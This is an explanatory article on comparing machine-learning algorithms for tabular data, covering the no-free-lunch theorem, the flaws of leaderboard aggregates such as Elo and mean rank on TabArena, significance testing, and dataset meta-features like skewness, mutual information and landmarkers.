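# What average benchmark scores hide, and how dataset characteristics show where learning algorithms succeed or fail

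## How are learning algorithms compared, and what is a meta-feature?

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns examples with known answers into a rule for predicting unknown answers. The examples usually come as a table, or dataset. Each row is one example, such as a person who took out a loan. Each attribute is an input column, such as age or income. Another column, the target, holds the answer, such as whether the person repaid the loan. The task is classification if the target is one of a few classes, and regression if it is a number.

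Dozens of learning algorithms are in use, and researchers usually compare them by running them all on the same collection of datasets and averaging the results. The averages rank the algorithms but don't show which kinds of dataset suit each one. Another approach is to measure properties of the datasets and chart how performance changes with them. This approach is older than most of the algorithms it is now used to study.

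### From held-out rows to a leaderboard

An algorithm that memorised its table would get every row right but be useless for the next loan applicant. Researchers therefore hide some rows during training and score the algorithm only on its predictions for those rows. One split can give a lucky score, so careful benchmarks repeat the process with different splits. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) cuts each dataset into three parts, trains on two, tests on the third, and rotates until every part has served as the test. It repeats this ten times with fresh cuts for datasets under 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones, where chance matters less. An algorithm's score on a dataset is the mean of the resulting 30 or 9 results.

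The measure of prediction quality depends on the type of target. Accuracy, the share of rows the model classifies correctly, is the simplest measure. For two-class targets, TabArena uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model rates a random row of one class above a random row of the other. For three or more classes, it uses log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. For numerical targets, it uses the root mean squared error.

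Most algorithms have settings that somebody must choose, and the choice can matter a good deal. For most models, Erickson and colleagues try the default settings plus 200 random configurations, then pick the best by a further round of cross-validation inside the training rows. A leaderboard entry is often a whole procedure, including tuning, and one algorithm may have several entries.

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of datasets used to compare learning algorithms, and a portfolio is the set of algorithms being compared. *OpenML Benchmarking Suites and the OpenML100* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2017) proposed a suite of 100 classification datasets, picked from the thousands on OpenML, a public repository. OpenML-CC18, also from OpenML, has 72 datasets, according to *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025). TabArena has 51, which its curators selected from 1,053 datasets in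 earlier benchmarks after excluding duplicates, artificially generated tables and tables derived from images, among others. Its first portfolio had 16 models.

Testing sixteen models on 51 datasets can produce up to 816 scores, too many to rank by eye. An aggregate score reduces an algorithm's results across the suite to one number, such as a mean accuracy, a mean rank, a win rate against the other algorithms, or an Elo rating like those used in chess. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a new model, presents a TabArena leaderboard of 99 methods. One of them is CatBoost, a widely used program that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tuned and ensembled version of CatBoost has a mean rank of 18.7, a win rate of 55.7% and an Elo rating of 1,169. Kumo-Tabular, among the strongest entries, has a mean rank of 6.2, a win rate of 94.6% and an Elo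 rating of 1,957.

Numbers like these work reasonably well for someone who wants one dependable default. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) accepts aggregates for this purpose, though it is otherwise critical of them.

### Meta-features and Rice's framework

A meta-feature is a number computed from a dataset that describes one of its properties. The number of rows is a meta-feature. Another is the share of rows in the rarest class, which is 5% in a table of 1,000 loans of which 50 went bad. Hundreds of others exist, from simple counts to the scores that quick algorithms get in a trial run on the dataset.

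Datasets on the same subject can differ widely in these numbers. Among TabArena's several credit-risk datasets, credit-g has 1,000 rows and 21 columns, while GiveMeSomeCredit has 150,000 rows and 11 columns. Bioresponse, a TabArena dataset on a different subject, has 3,751 rows and 1,777 columns. One algorithm is unlikely to be the best choice for all three.

The standard way to organise this thought comes from John Rice's 1976 paper *The Algorithm Selection Problem*. Rice had solvers for partial differential equations in mind, and others later carried the scheme over to sorting, forecasting, optimisation and machine learning. It has four sets:

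- The problems. In machine learning each problem x is a dataset.
- The features, meaning measurable properties of the problems. For datasets these are the meta-features, and f(x) is the list of their values for dataset x.
- The algorithms, which is to say the portfolio.
- The performance values, where y(a, x) is the score of algorithm a on dataset x.

Rice's problem is to find a mapping S from features to algorithms such that the algorithm S(f(x)) gets the best possible score on x. The mapping must depend only on f(x), since the purpose is to choose an algorithm without first running every algorithm on x.

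A small table with made-up numbers shows the pieces together.

| Dataset | Rows | Share of rarest class | Accuracy, linear model | Accuracy, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 45% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| B | 1,400 | 30% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| C | 20,000 | 40% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| D | 90,000 | 12% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The first column lists the problems, the next two hold the meta-features, and the last two hold the performance of a two-algorithm portfolio. Both algorithms have a mean accuracy of 0.8325, but the linear model is more accurate on the two small datasets and boosted trees are more accurate on the two large ones. Even a crude mapping, such as "linear model below 10,000 rows, boosted trees above", picks the more accurate algorithm for all four datasets.

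Four datasets are too few to prove anything. Finding the mapping from meta-features to scores is itself a learning problem, in which each dataset is a single row, the meta-features are the attributes and the scores are the targets. A suite of 51 datasets therefore provides only 51 training rows. Rice's scheme also doesn't guarantee that anyone has measured the right properties. Two datasets can have the same size and class balance even though one has an obvious pattern and the other is pure noise.

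### Inductive bias

Performance depends on the dataset because no set of examples logically determines what happens in cases outside it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8, and 11 for 11, but these examples don't logically determine what it returns for 0.

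In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. Almost everyone will guess 0, assuming that the function returns its input. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the result wrapped around at 19 as a clock wraps around at 12, fits just as well and returns 9. Preferring 0 therefore requires an assumption that is not in the data. An algorithm's inductive bias is the set of built-in assumptions that lead it to prefer some of the fitting patterns over others.

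Each family of learning algorithms has its own built-in assumption about the data. A linear model is based on the assumption that the target changes in proportion to the attributes. Nearest-neighbour methods predict a row's target from the targets of the most similar rows, which works if similar rows have similar targets. A decision tree splits the data by thresholds on one attribute at a time.

Suppose the risk of default drops sharply once income passes a certain level. A decision tree can capture that drop with one split, whereas a linear model spreads it across the whole range of incomes. If the risk instead falls steadily as income rises, the linear model needs only one slope, while the tree has to approximate it with a series of steps, each estimated from a fraction of the rows. Neither bias is better in general, so researchers hope to find measurable properties of a dataset, called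 meta-features, that indicate which bias fits it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A famous theorem concerns whether one learning algorithm can be better than another in general, but people often claim it proves more than it does.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Somebody has tasted six and knows which were tasty, and an algorithm must classify the other two. There are four possible cases: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it makes no mistakes in one case, one mistake in two cases, and two mistakes in the remaining case, so its average error is (0 + ½ + ½ + 1)/4, or one half. Another algorithm may do well in a different case, but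 its average is the same. This holds for any labels on the six known bowls, so the average is also one half over all 256 ways of labelling the eight.

Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training data, averaged uniformly over all possible target functions, meaning all possible ways of assigning answers to inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues use a counting argument for the case of k classes. Among the functions that fit the training data, exactly one in k assigns any given class to any given unseen input, so every guess is right with probability 1/k, regardless of the amount of training data.

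The theorem covers only unseen inputs; on inputs from the training data, an algorithm that remembers the answers beats one that ignores them. The result also depends on how errors are counted. It holds for zero-one loss, under which a prediction is either right or wrong, but Wolpert notes that with squared error some algorithms have an advantage from the start. For example, if the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the training data give no information about it, always predicting ½ gives a squared error of ¼, while always predicting 0 gives ½ on average.

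The theorem also applies to choosing algorithms by their benchmark scores. When used to choose an algorithm, cross-validation picks the one with the best score on held-out rows, while anti-cross-validation picks the one with the worst. Wolpert (2020) stresses in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the two do equally well in the uniform average. Everyone still prefers cross-validation, but this preference depends on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has yet managed to formalise.

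### What the theorem does not show

Algorithms may still differ in how well they perform on the datasets people actually have. The uniform average gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and nearly all of them are random noise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on earlier critics, point out that assuming this average means assuming that learning is impossible, because the next label is still fifty-fifty however many examples a learner has seen. All algorithms are equal under that assumption, but this is little evidence about how they compare on real data. Wolpert does not claim otherwise, and describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions.

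There is also direct evidence that real datasets are very different from uniform draws. Random data almost never compresses. The chance that a random string of bits has a description 100 bits shorter than itself is below one in 10²⁹. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They trained neural networks on classification tables from OpenML, compressed the networks, and used them to encode the class labels. On most of the tables, the compressed network and the corrections it needed took up much less space than a plain list of the labels. Labels that a network can compress contain regularities, which an algorithm biased towards simple regularities can exploit. Goldblum and colleagues also reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs, which still favoured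 the correct labels over random ones.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible algorithm with a preference for simplicity can serve for a very wide range of problems. They may well be right, and that would explain why some algorithms rank near the top of every leaderboard. But we still can't tell from this which algorithm is best on a given table, because linear models, trees and neural networks exploit different regularities. Wolpert replied to critics that showing real problems are not uniform does not, by itself, show which algorithm to use. An algorithm's performance depends on how well its bias matches the problems it is used on.

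A weaker form of the theorem does not need a uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Such situations exist somewhere among all possible problems, but only experiments can show whether, and how often, they occur in data such as loan records and hospital tables.

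Generalizing from experiments on past datasets also requires an assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the counting argument from single inputs to whole problems. Even complete knowledge of every problem met so far leaves all possibilities for the next one open, and in equal numbers. Anyone who fits Rice's mapping from meta-features to algorithms on one suite and uses it on a new dataset is therefore assuming that the new dataset resembles the old ones in the ways that matter for choosing an algorithm.

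## What does an average over datasets leave out?

Suppose algorithm A has an accuracy of 0.80 on each of six datasets, while algorithm B has 0.95 on three of them and 0.65 on the other three. Both have a mean accuracy of 0.80, so a leaderboard of averages would show a tie, although the two algorithms differ by 15 percentage points on every dataset.

The tie depends on which datasets are in the suite. Adding two more datasets of the kind that suits B raises its mean to (5 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.65)/8 = 0.8375, while A stays at 0.80. Adding two of the other kind instead lowers B's mean to 0.7625. B's mean combines its accuracy on each kind of dataset with the number of each kind in the suite, and a leaderboard shows only that mean.

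### Scores, ranks and ratings

A mean score makes sense only if a point on one dataset is worth about as much as a point on another. Accuracies at least share a scale, but errors on numerical targets often don't. In *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, Painsky (2026) gives the example of two datasets with typical errors around 0.1 and 100, where the first hardly affects the mean.

This happens with real leaderboards too. TabArena's 13 regression datasets include house prices in dollars and wine ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top 20 entries on these datasets by their plain mean error. The best two differ by 91.2, or 1.41%, which puts the mean error at around 6,500. No error on a wine rating can exceed 10, so the wine data barely affect the mean. Oh also computed an effect size for each pair of entries, dividing the mean difference across datasets by the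 standard deviation of the differences. It is close to 0.28 for nearly every pair, as one would expect if the whole difference came from a single dataset, which would give 1/√13, or 0.277.

A normalised score removes the units by rescaling the errors on each dataset. In TabArena's version, the best algorithm gets 1, the median algorithm gets 0, and the formula for the rest is

score = max(0, (median error − own error) / (median error − best error)).

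If the best error on a dataset is 0.10 and the median is 0.20, an error of 0.12 gets a normalised score of 0.8. Errors of 0.25 and 0.60 both score 0, so a normalised score can't distinguish a slightly weak result from a very bad one. TabArena also has a measure that can distinguish them, called improvability, which is the percentage by which the best error on the dataset is lower than the algorithm's own. This is 17% for an error of 0.12, 60% for 0.25 and 83% for 0.60.

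An algorithm's mean rank is its average place across the datasets, where 1 is best, and it does not depend on units. Ranking discards the size of the differences, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.3. Painsky also points out that the gap between first and fifth place counts the same as the usually negligible gap between 21st and 25th.

A less obvious problem is that an algorithm's rank depends on which other algorithms are in the portfolio. Suppose A beats B on three of five datasets, and someone then adds a third algorithm, C.

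| | A and B alone | With C added |
|---|---|---|
| Order on datasets 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Order on datasets 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |
| Mean rank of A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mean rank of B | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Adding C to the comparison moves B ahead of A in average rank, even though A still beats B on three of the five datasets. This happens because C is worse than B on all five datasets and comes between B and A only on those where A loses to B.

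The win rate, the share of one-to-one comparisons that an algorithm wins, has the same problem. With C in the portfolio, A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 7. With m algorithms and no ties, the win rate equals (m − mean rank)/(m − 1), so it always puts the algorithms in the same order as the mean rank does.

Elo ratings turn the same wins and losses into a scale on which differences predict results. If two algorithms have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should beat the second with probability

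1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. TabArena anchors the scale by assigning a rating of 1,000 to a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with default settings. Elo ratings also don't reflect the size of each win. If every algorithm is compared with every other on every dataset, maximum-likelihood ratings rank the algorithms by total wins, so Elo would also place B above A once C is in the portfolio.

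The harmonic mean rank gives much more weight to first places. It is the reciprocal of the average of 1/rank. An algorithm that comes first on half the datasets and 28th on the other half has an ordinary mean rank of 14.5 but a harmonic mean rank of 1.9.

These choices made a large difference on TabArena's first leaderboard, which had 44 entries. The table gives Erickson and colleagues' figures for five of these entries, all tuned and ensembled.

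| Entry | Elo | Mean rank | Harmonic mean rank | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1,569 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 1 |
| TabM | 1,552 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 4 |
| CatBoost | 1,489 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 0 |
| ModernNCA | 1,435 | 13.9 | 5.0 | 3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 1,414 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 11 |

RealMLP, a neural network, led the leaderboard on Elo and mean rank but won only one dataset. Its 17-point Elo lead over TabM, another neural network, corresponds to a 52% chance of beating it. TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pre-trained on many tables that predicts on a new table without ordinary training. It won the most datasets but ranked eleventh on Elo.

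TabPFNv2's Elo rating is low partly because it includes datasets the model never ran on. TabPFNv2 accepts at most 10,000 training rows, 500 attributes and 10 classes, so Erickson and colleagues could run it on only 33 of the 51 datasets. For the other 18, they filled in the results of the default random forest, whose mean rank is 33.1. If the forest ranks about as low on those 18 as it does overall, TabPFNv2's mean rank on the other 33 is roughly 5. TabPFNv2 also leads by a large margin on the leaderboard they published for those 33 datasets alone.

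Counting wins instead of averaging scores also leaves out information, because it ignores every place below first. In the results Painsky examined for the TabZilla benchmark's 36 difficult datasets, CatBoost and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, won equally often, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost only 5. Painsky therefore estimates an algorithm's chance of winning the next dataset from its first, second and third places together, which puts XGBoost ahead. In tests on held-out datasets, this method predicted the winner somewhat better than counting wins did, with an average log loss of 1.78 against 1.86.

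### Is the lead more than luck?

A benchmark suite is a sample of datasets, and a different sample would give different averages. In the early 2000s, researchers had no agreed way to account for this. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, surveyed five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning and found that between a quarter and a half of the relevant ones used some statistical procedure to compare algorithms overall. Most of these used t-tests, which, like the mean, require comparable units and can be distorted by one extreme dataset.

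Demšar recommended a different procedure, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which became the usual one. It counts each dataset as a single measurement. For two algorithms, the test takes the difference between their scores on each dataset, ranks the differences by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks separately for the datasets each algorithm won. Demšar applied it to a decision-tree program called C4.5 and a version with one setting tuned. On 14 datasets, the tuned version was better on ten, worse on two and tied on two. The ranks in its favour added up to 93 and those against it to 12. With 14 datasets, the result is significant at the 5% level if the smaller of the two sums is 21 or less, so Demšar concluded that the two versions really differ.

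For three or more algorithms Demšar recommended starting with the Friedman test, which checks whether the algorithms differ at all. With n datasets and m algorithms, the test statistic is

S = 12/(nm(m + 1)) × Σ (Rⱼ − n(m + 1)/2)²,

where Rⱼ is the sum of algorithm j's ranks. In the example with A, B and C, the rank sums are 9, 8 and 13, whereas equal algorithms would have 10 each on average. S is then 12/60 × (1 + 4 + 9) = 2.8, well short of the value of about 6 needed at the 5% level. Five datasets are too few to show that the three algorithms differ, so nobody should make much of B overtaking A.

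If the Friedman test finds a difference, a follow-up test is needed to identify which pairs of algorithms differ. In one common test, two algorithms count as different if their mean ranks are further apart than a threshold called the critical difference. Demšar introduced a diagram that places the algorithms along a line by mean rank and joins those too close to separate. In Erickson and colleagues' diagrams for TabArena, the joined group at the top always included both boosted trees and a neural network.

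The follow-up test uses mean ranks, so its result for two algorithms also depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, constructed an extreme case with 20 datasets. Algorithm A scores 50 on ten of them and 80 on the other ten, and algorithm B does the reverse. A test of these two alone gives a p-value of 1, which is no evidence of a difference. After Benavoli and colleagues added three other algorithms, the mean ranks of A and B were 1.5 places apart. This exceeded the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference between A and B became significant.

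They found the same problem with real results. They compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a more elaborate version of it on 54 datasets, each time together with two of five other classifiers. The difference between naive Bayes and the elaborate version was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers, although the scores of both versions stayed the same throughout.

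Researchers can skew mean ranks unintentionally by including variants of their own algorithm in the comparison. Suppose a new algorithm and an old one each win half the datasets, and the paper also includes three weaker variants of the new algorithm. The new algorithm comes second wherever the old one wins, but the old one comes fifth wherever the new one wins, because the variants beat it too. The mean ranks are then 1.5 for the new algorithm and 3 for the old.

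Benavoli and colleagues advise testing each pair of algorithms separately with the Wilcoxon test, correcting for the number of pairs, so that no third algorithm can affect the comparison between two. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) proposes a matrix of pairwise results for the same reason. However, pairwise results may not produce a ranking, since A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, each on most datasets.

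### How few datasets can reverse a ranking

Another check is to remove datasets and see whether the leader stays ahead. Oh did this for ten public leaderboards, including the three parts of TabArena, which have 30 datasets with two classes, 8 with more than two, and 13 with numerical targets. For each of the 190 pairs among the top 20 entries, Oh checked whether the entry with the better mean had an effect size above 0.2, whether it won on more than 60% of the datasets, and whether reversing the order would require removing more than a fifth of them.

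The leader failed at least one check in 61% of the pairs on the two-class datasets, 59% on the datasets with more classes and 58% on the regression datasets. It failed the removal check most often in all three groups.

These figures somewhat overstate how fragile the rankings are. The removal check drops the datasets that most favour the leader, so it describes the worst case. Some of the pairs are also differently tuned versions of the same model, so we would expect them to score alike. Still, it is hard to call an entry better in general if it loses its lead when a handful of datasets are removed.

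Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) collected practical advice from COSEAL, a research network on choosing and configuring algorithms, in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*. They advise against relying on a single aggregate and recommend also reporting the median, quartiles and spread, and plotting the whole distribution where possible. For algorithms A and B at the start of this section, such a plot would show one cluster at 0.80 for A and two clusters, at 0.65 and 0.95, for B.

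They also recommend not averaging over groups of problems that a user can easily tell apart. Their example comes from optimisation, where the number of dimensions is known before anyone chooses an optimiser, so an average over small and large problems is of little use. Similarly, someone with a table of 800 rows would rather see results for tables of that size than an average that includes tables with 100,000 rows. Eimer and colleagues give the type of task as another case, and advise keeping two-class, multi-class and regression datasets separate.

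Splitting the results and testing each subset makes false positives more likely. Eimer and colleagues warn that a researcher who applies a test with a 5% significance level to 20 subsets of the data should expect one significant result by chance alone. They want researchers to choose their tests, and by implication their subsets, before seeing the results.

### Which models does the best result require?

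Tschalzev and colleagues go further and classify every model on every dataset. They use TabArena, which suits this purpose because its maintainers keep the results for each fold, meaning each of a dataset's 9 or 30 train-and-test splits. By June 2026 the benchmark had grown from 16 models to 27, including 12 tabular foundation models, on the same 51 datasets.

On each dataset, Tschalzev and colleagues first find the model with the lowest mean error. They then compare it with every other model by a one-sided Wilcoxon test at the 5% level, using the differences between the two models' errors on the same folds. The peak set of the dataset consists of the best model and all the models it does not significantly beat. They define four terms:

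- A model is *irreplaceable* on a dataset if it is the only member of the peak set.
- A model is *sufficient* if it belongs to the peak set, alone or with others.
- A model is *fallible* if the model with the median error significantly beats it.
- A model is *redundant* if it is neither sufficient nor fallible.

A model's irreplaceability score is the number of datasets on which it is irreplaceable, and its sufficiency and fallibility scores are similar counts.

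Tschalzev and colleagues then compared these counts with the usual aggregates. Elo, mean rank and win rate put the models in nearly the same order, and the normalised score and improvability mostly agree with them. Of the new counts, fallibility corresponds most closely to the usual aggregates and irreplaceability least, so models seem to reach the top of the leaderboard mainly by avoiding bad results.

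They checked this with two hypothetical models. One ranks sixth on every fold of every dataset, so it is never the best choice, yet it comes first on the leaderboard by both Elo and mean rank because no real model has a mean rank better than 6. The other comes either first or last. Even when it is first on more than half of the datasets, it misses the top ten on four of the five main aggregates, all except the harmonic mean rank.

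Adding a hypothetical model brings the portfolio to 28 models. If that model ranks first on 28 datasets and last on the other 23, its mean rank is (28 × 1 + 23 × 28)/51, or 13.2. It would have to rank first on about 42 of the 51 datasets to match the mean rank of the model that is always sixth. No real model is quite this erratic, but in another large benchmark nearly every algorithm ranked first on some dataset and last on another.

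Among the real models, nine of the 27 are irreplaceable on at least one dataset. TabICLv2, a foundation model, is irreplaceable on nine datasets, the highest count that Tschalzev and colleagues mention. CatBoost is irreplaceable on three, and TabPFN-2.6, TabDPT, SAP-RPT-OSS and ModernNCA on one each. The remaining three models are TabPFN-2.5, TabM and TabSTAR. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 have similar results on the usual aggregates, but each is irreplaceable on several datasets where the other is not. CatBoost, TabDPT and ModernNCA do badly on many datasets and rarely reach the peak set, yet each has at least one dataset where no other model equals it.

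RealMLP, by contrast, led TabArena at launch, but it is now irreplaceable on no dataset, reaches the peak set on only two and ranks 13th for sufficiency. Newer models explain only part of this, since RealMLP won just one dataset on the original leaderboard too. Its strength is that it rarely does badly, and only one model has a better fallibility score.

### How far to trust the nine

The list of nine irreplaceable models depends on significance tests that have several weaknesses, some of which Tschalzev and colleagues acknowledge. A non-significant difference does not show that two models are equal, because a real difference may be too small to detect with nine folds. On a noisy dataset, many models may enter the peak set only because the test can't separate them, and all of them then count as sufficient. To show that two models are equally good, a researcher would have to state how large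 a difference matters and test whether the actual difference is smaller.

Another weakness is that the Wilcoxon test treats the thirty folds of a dataset as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Any two training sets from the same three-way split share half their rows, and each new split reuses the same data. Thirty folds therefore contain much less information than thirty independent measurements. Demšar discusses this problem and avoids it by using one score per dataset, since different datasets are independent of each other. Tschalzev and colleagues can't do that because they want a verdict on each dataset separately.

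The number of folds also varies with dataset size. Small datasets have noisier results but get 30 folds rather than 9, so the chance that a given difference counts as significant may depend on size for reasons unrelated to the models. Anyone relating irreplaceability to dataset size would have to allow for this.

Another problem is that the procedure picks the best model and tests it on the same folds, which makes false positives more likely. Suppose two models are equally good and far ahead of the rest. The procedure runs a one-sided test on whichever scores higher, so even with independent folds it would call one of them irreplaceable about 10% of the time, not 5%. If all 51 datasets were like this, about five would have a spurious irreplaceable model. The real number is probably lower, since few datasets will have exactly two equal leaders, but four of the nine models are on the list because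 of a single dataset.

Irreplaceability also depends on the portfolio, and it can change even more abruptly than mean rank. If somebody submits a near-copy of an irreplaceable model, both enter the peak set and neither is irreplaceable, even though the original is as good as before. Tschalzev and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a slightly altered copy of an old model gets no credit for irreplaceability, however high its Elo rating. But successors can have the same effect as copies. When Tschalzev and colleagues added the models in order of release, TabPFNv2 was irreplaceable on 17 datasets when it appeared. After the release of later versions and rivals, it is no longer among the nine irreplaceable models. Counting by release date or model family gives a fairer picture of what each model contributed.

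One of the nine, TabSTAR, may not belong there, because its pre-training data included some of the datasets that TabArena uses for testing. Its strong results may therefore come from training on the test answers.

None of this affects the two hypothetical models, whose ranks are fixed in advance and need no test, so the claim that Elo and mean rank reward consistency is secure. RealMLP's case is also fairly secure because it doesn't depend on one or two close results. It is much less certain which models have a single irreplaceable dataset, though Tschalzev and colleagues report that the usual significance levels of 1%, 5% and 10% all give reasonable results.

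### What averages are good for

If nobody can tell in advance which kind of dataset comes next, a poor mean rank is a fair summary of a model that comes first on 28 datasets and last on 23. A user who picks it has close to an even chance of getting the worst model in the portfolio. The model that is always sixth is a better choice for most people, at least if its performance is not far behind that of the first-place model.

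An average is useful if the datasets in a suite are a fair sample of those that people will meet, because the mean score then estimates how well an algorithm will do on the next one. Someone who knows nothing else about that dataset should choose the algorithm with the best expected score. Many suites are not fair samples, but the same doubt applies to any other summary of the same results.

Oh also accepts this use of averages, and objects only to concluding that an algorithm is generally superior because it is best on average. Tschalzev and colleagues suggest using their counts together with the leaderboard. Someone with a new dataset would start with a model that rarely fails, such as TabPFN-2.6, then try one that often reaches the peak set, such as TabICLv2. If time allows, they would also try models such as CatBoost and ModernNCA, which are occasionally the only ones to reach it.

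This advice works because users can test models on their own data. The more models they can try, the less they need a safe default and the more they gain from variety among them. Erickson and colleagues found that a simulated ensemble of all the models in TabArena outperformed every individual model, and they warn that a single leaderboard number makes lower-ranked models look unnecessary when they are not.

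However, trying every model takes a lot of computation, and the counts don't help narrow the choice for a particular dataset. They show that CatBoost is irreplaceable on three datasets, but not what those three have in common or how to recognise a fourth. Finding that out requires measuring the characteristics of the datasets.

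## What can be measured about a dataset?

The open-source Python library pymfe can compute 105 measures of a dataset, which pymfe's *Meta-feature Description Table* sorts into nine groups. Most of the important ones are easy to work out by hand on a dataset of eight rows, with one attribute and two classes:

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

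Low values belong to class 0 and high values to class 1, except that 4 and 5 are the wrong way round.

### Counts and statistics

The simplest meta-features are counts and ratios, such as the number of classes or the share of attributes that are categorical, meaning that their values are names rather than numbers. With n rows and d attributes, a typical one is

rows per attribute = n/d,

which is 8 here. Rivolli, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-features for meta-learning*, treat a very small value as a warning of overfitting, since a model with many attributes and few rows can easily fit accidents of the sample.

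Counting rows and columns takes almost no computation, but the counts don't always reflect how much information a dataset contains. Replacing each row with ten copies of it multiplies the ratio of rows to columns, n/d, by ten without adding any information. Converting a column of 50 region names into 50 yes-or-no columns lowers n/d, even though the information is the same.

Statistical meta-features describe how the values of numerical attributes are distributed. Skewness, for example, measures asymmetry:

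skewness = (1/n) Σ ((xᵢ − x̄)/s)³,

where x̄ is the attribute's mean and s its standard deviation. Incomes usually have a high positive skewness because a few people earn far more than the rest, which can cause trouble for methods that assume bell-shaped distributions. The cost is proportional to n × d.

The values 1 to 8 are symmetric, so their skewness is 0. It would be 0 for all 70 ways of dividing the eight rows equally between two classes, including the trivially easy one with 1 to 4 in class 0, because skewness, like most statistical meta-features, ignores the target. Skewness is also sensitive to outliers. Changing the 8 to 80 raises it to 2.2, though a decision tree would still split the data in the same place. *Data Understanding Survey* (Merris and Andersen, 2025) lists this sensitivity as a drawback of both skewness and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution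 are.

A few statistical measures do use the target. Wilks' lambda is the share of an attribute's variation that remains within the classes. In the tiny dataset, the class means are 2.75 and 6.25. The squared distances of the rows from their own class mean add up to 17.5, and those from the overall mean add up to 42, so Wilks' lambda is 17.5/42, or 0.417. It is 0 when the classes are completely separate and 1 when their means are the same.

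### Entropy and mutual information

Information-theoretic meta-features treat every column as categorical and measure uncertainty in bits. The class entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of rows in class k. Two equal classes have an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible for two classes, while a table of loans of which 5% went bad has 0.29 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing an attribute's value reduces this entropy. It is meant to measure how useful each attribute is on its own. Numerical attributes must first be cut into intervals. With a cut at 3.5, the three rows with lower values are all in class 0, so their entropy is zero. Of the five rows with higher values, four are in class 1 and one is in class 0, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. The average remaining entropy is 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45 bits, so the cut reduces the entropy by about 0.55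 bits. A rule that predicts class 0 below 3.5 and class 1 above it makes one error in eight.

The result depends heavily on how the values are divided. Cutting them into two equal halves at 4.5 gains only 0.19 bits. Treating each of the eight values as its own category gains the full 1 bit, because every value occurs once and so identifies its class. For the same reason, a column of customer numbers has the highest possible mutual information with any target, but is useless for predicting anything about new customers.

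The same problem affects other measures. The equivalent number of attributes, which is the class entropy divided by the mean mutual information, estimates how many attributes of average quality it would take to determine the class. This dataset has only one attribute, but the estimate is 5.3, 1.8 or 1, depending on which of the three ways of cutting the attribute is used.

Computing mutual information takes little more than sorting and counting each column, but it covers only one attribute at a time. Suppose a row belongs to class 1 exactly when two yes-or-no attributes differ. If all four combinations are equally common, each attribute has a mutual information of 0 with the class, even though the two together determine it.

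### Landmarkers and tree shapes

Another way to characterise a dataset is to run a fast, simple algorithm on it and record the score. Pfahringer, Bensusan and Giraud-Carrier (2000) developed this approach, which they called landmarking, in *Meta-Learning by Landmarking Various Learning Algorithms*. The simple algorithm is called a landmarker, and its score is usually its accuracy, 1 − errors / rows tested.

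Landmarkers should have different inductive biases, because several variants of one algorithm add little information. They should also run in at most about n log n time. Some of the statistical tests in earlier work took time proportional to n³, which is long enough to run a sophisticated learning algorithm instead.

One experiment used four landmarkers. Three were decision trees with a single split: one on the most informative attribute, one on the least informative, and one on a random attribute. The fourth was a nearest-neighbour classifier that used only the most informative attributes. If even the best single split does badly, the classes probably depend on combinations of attributes.

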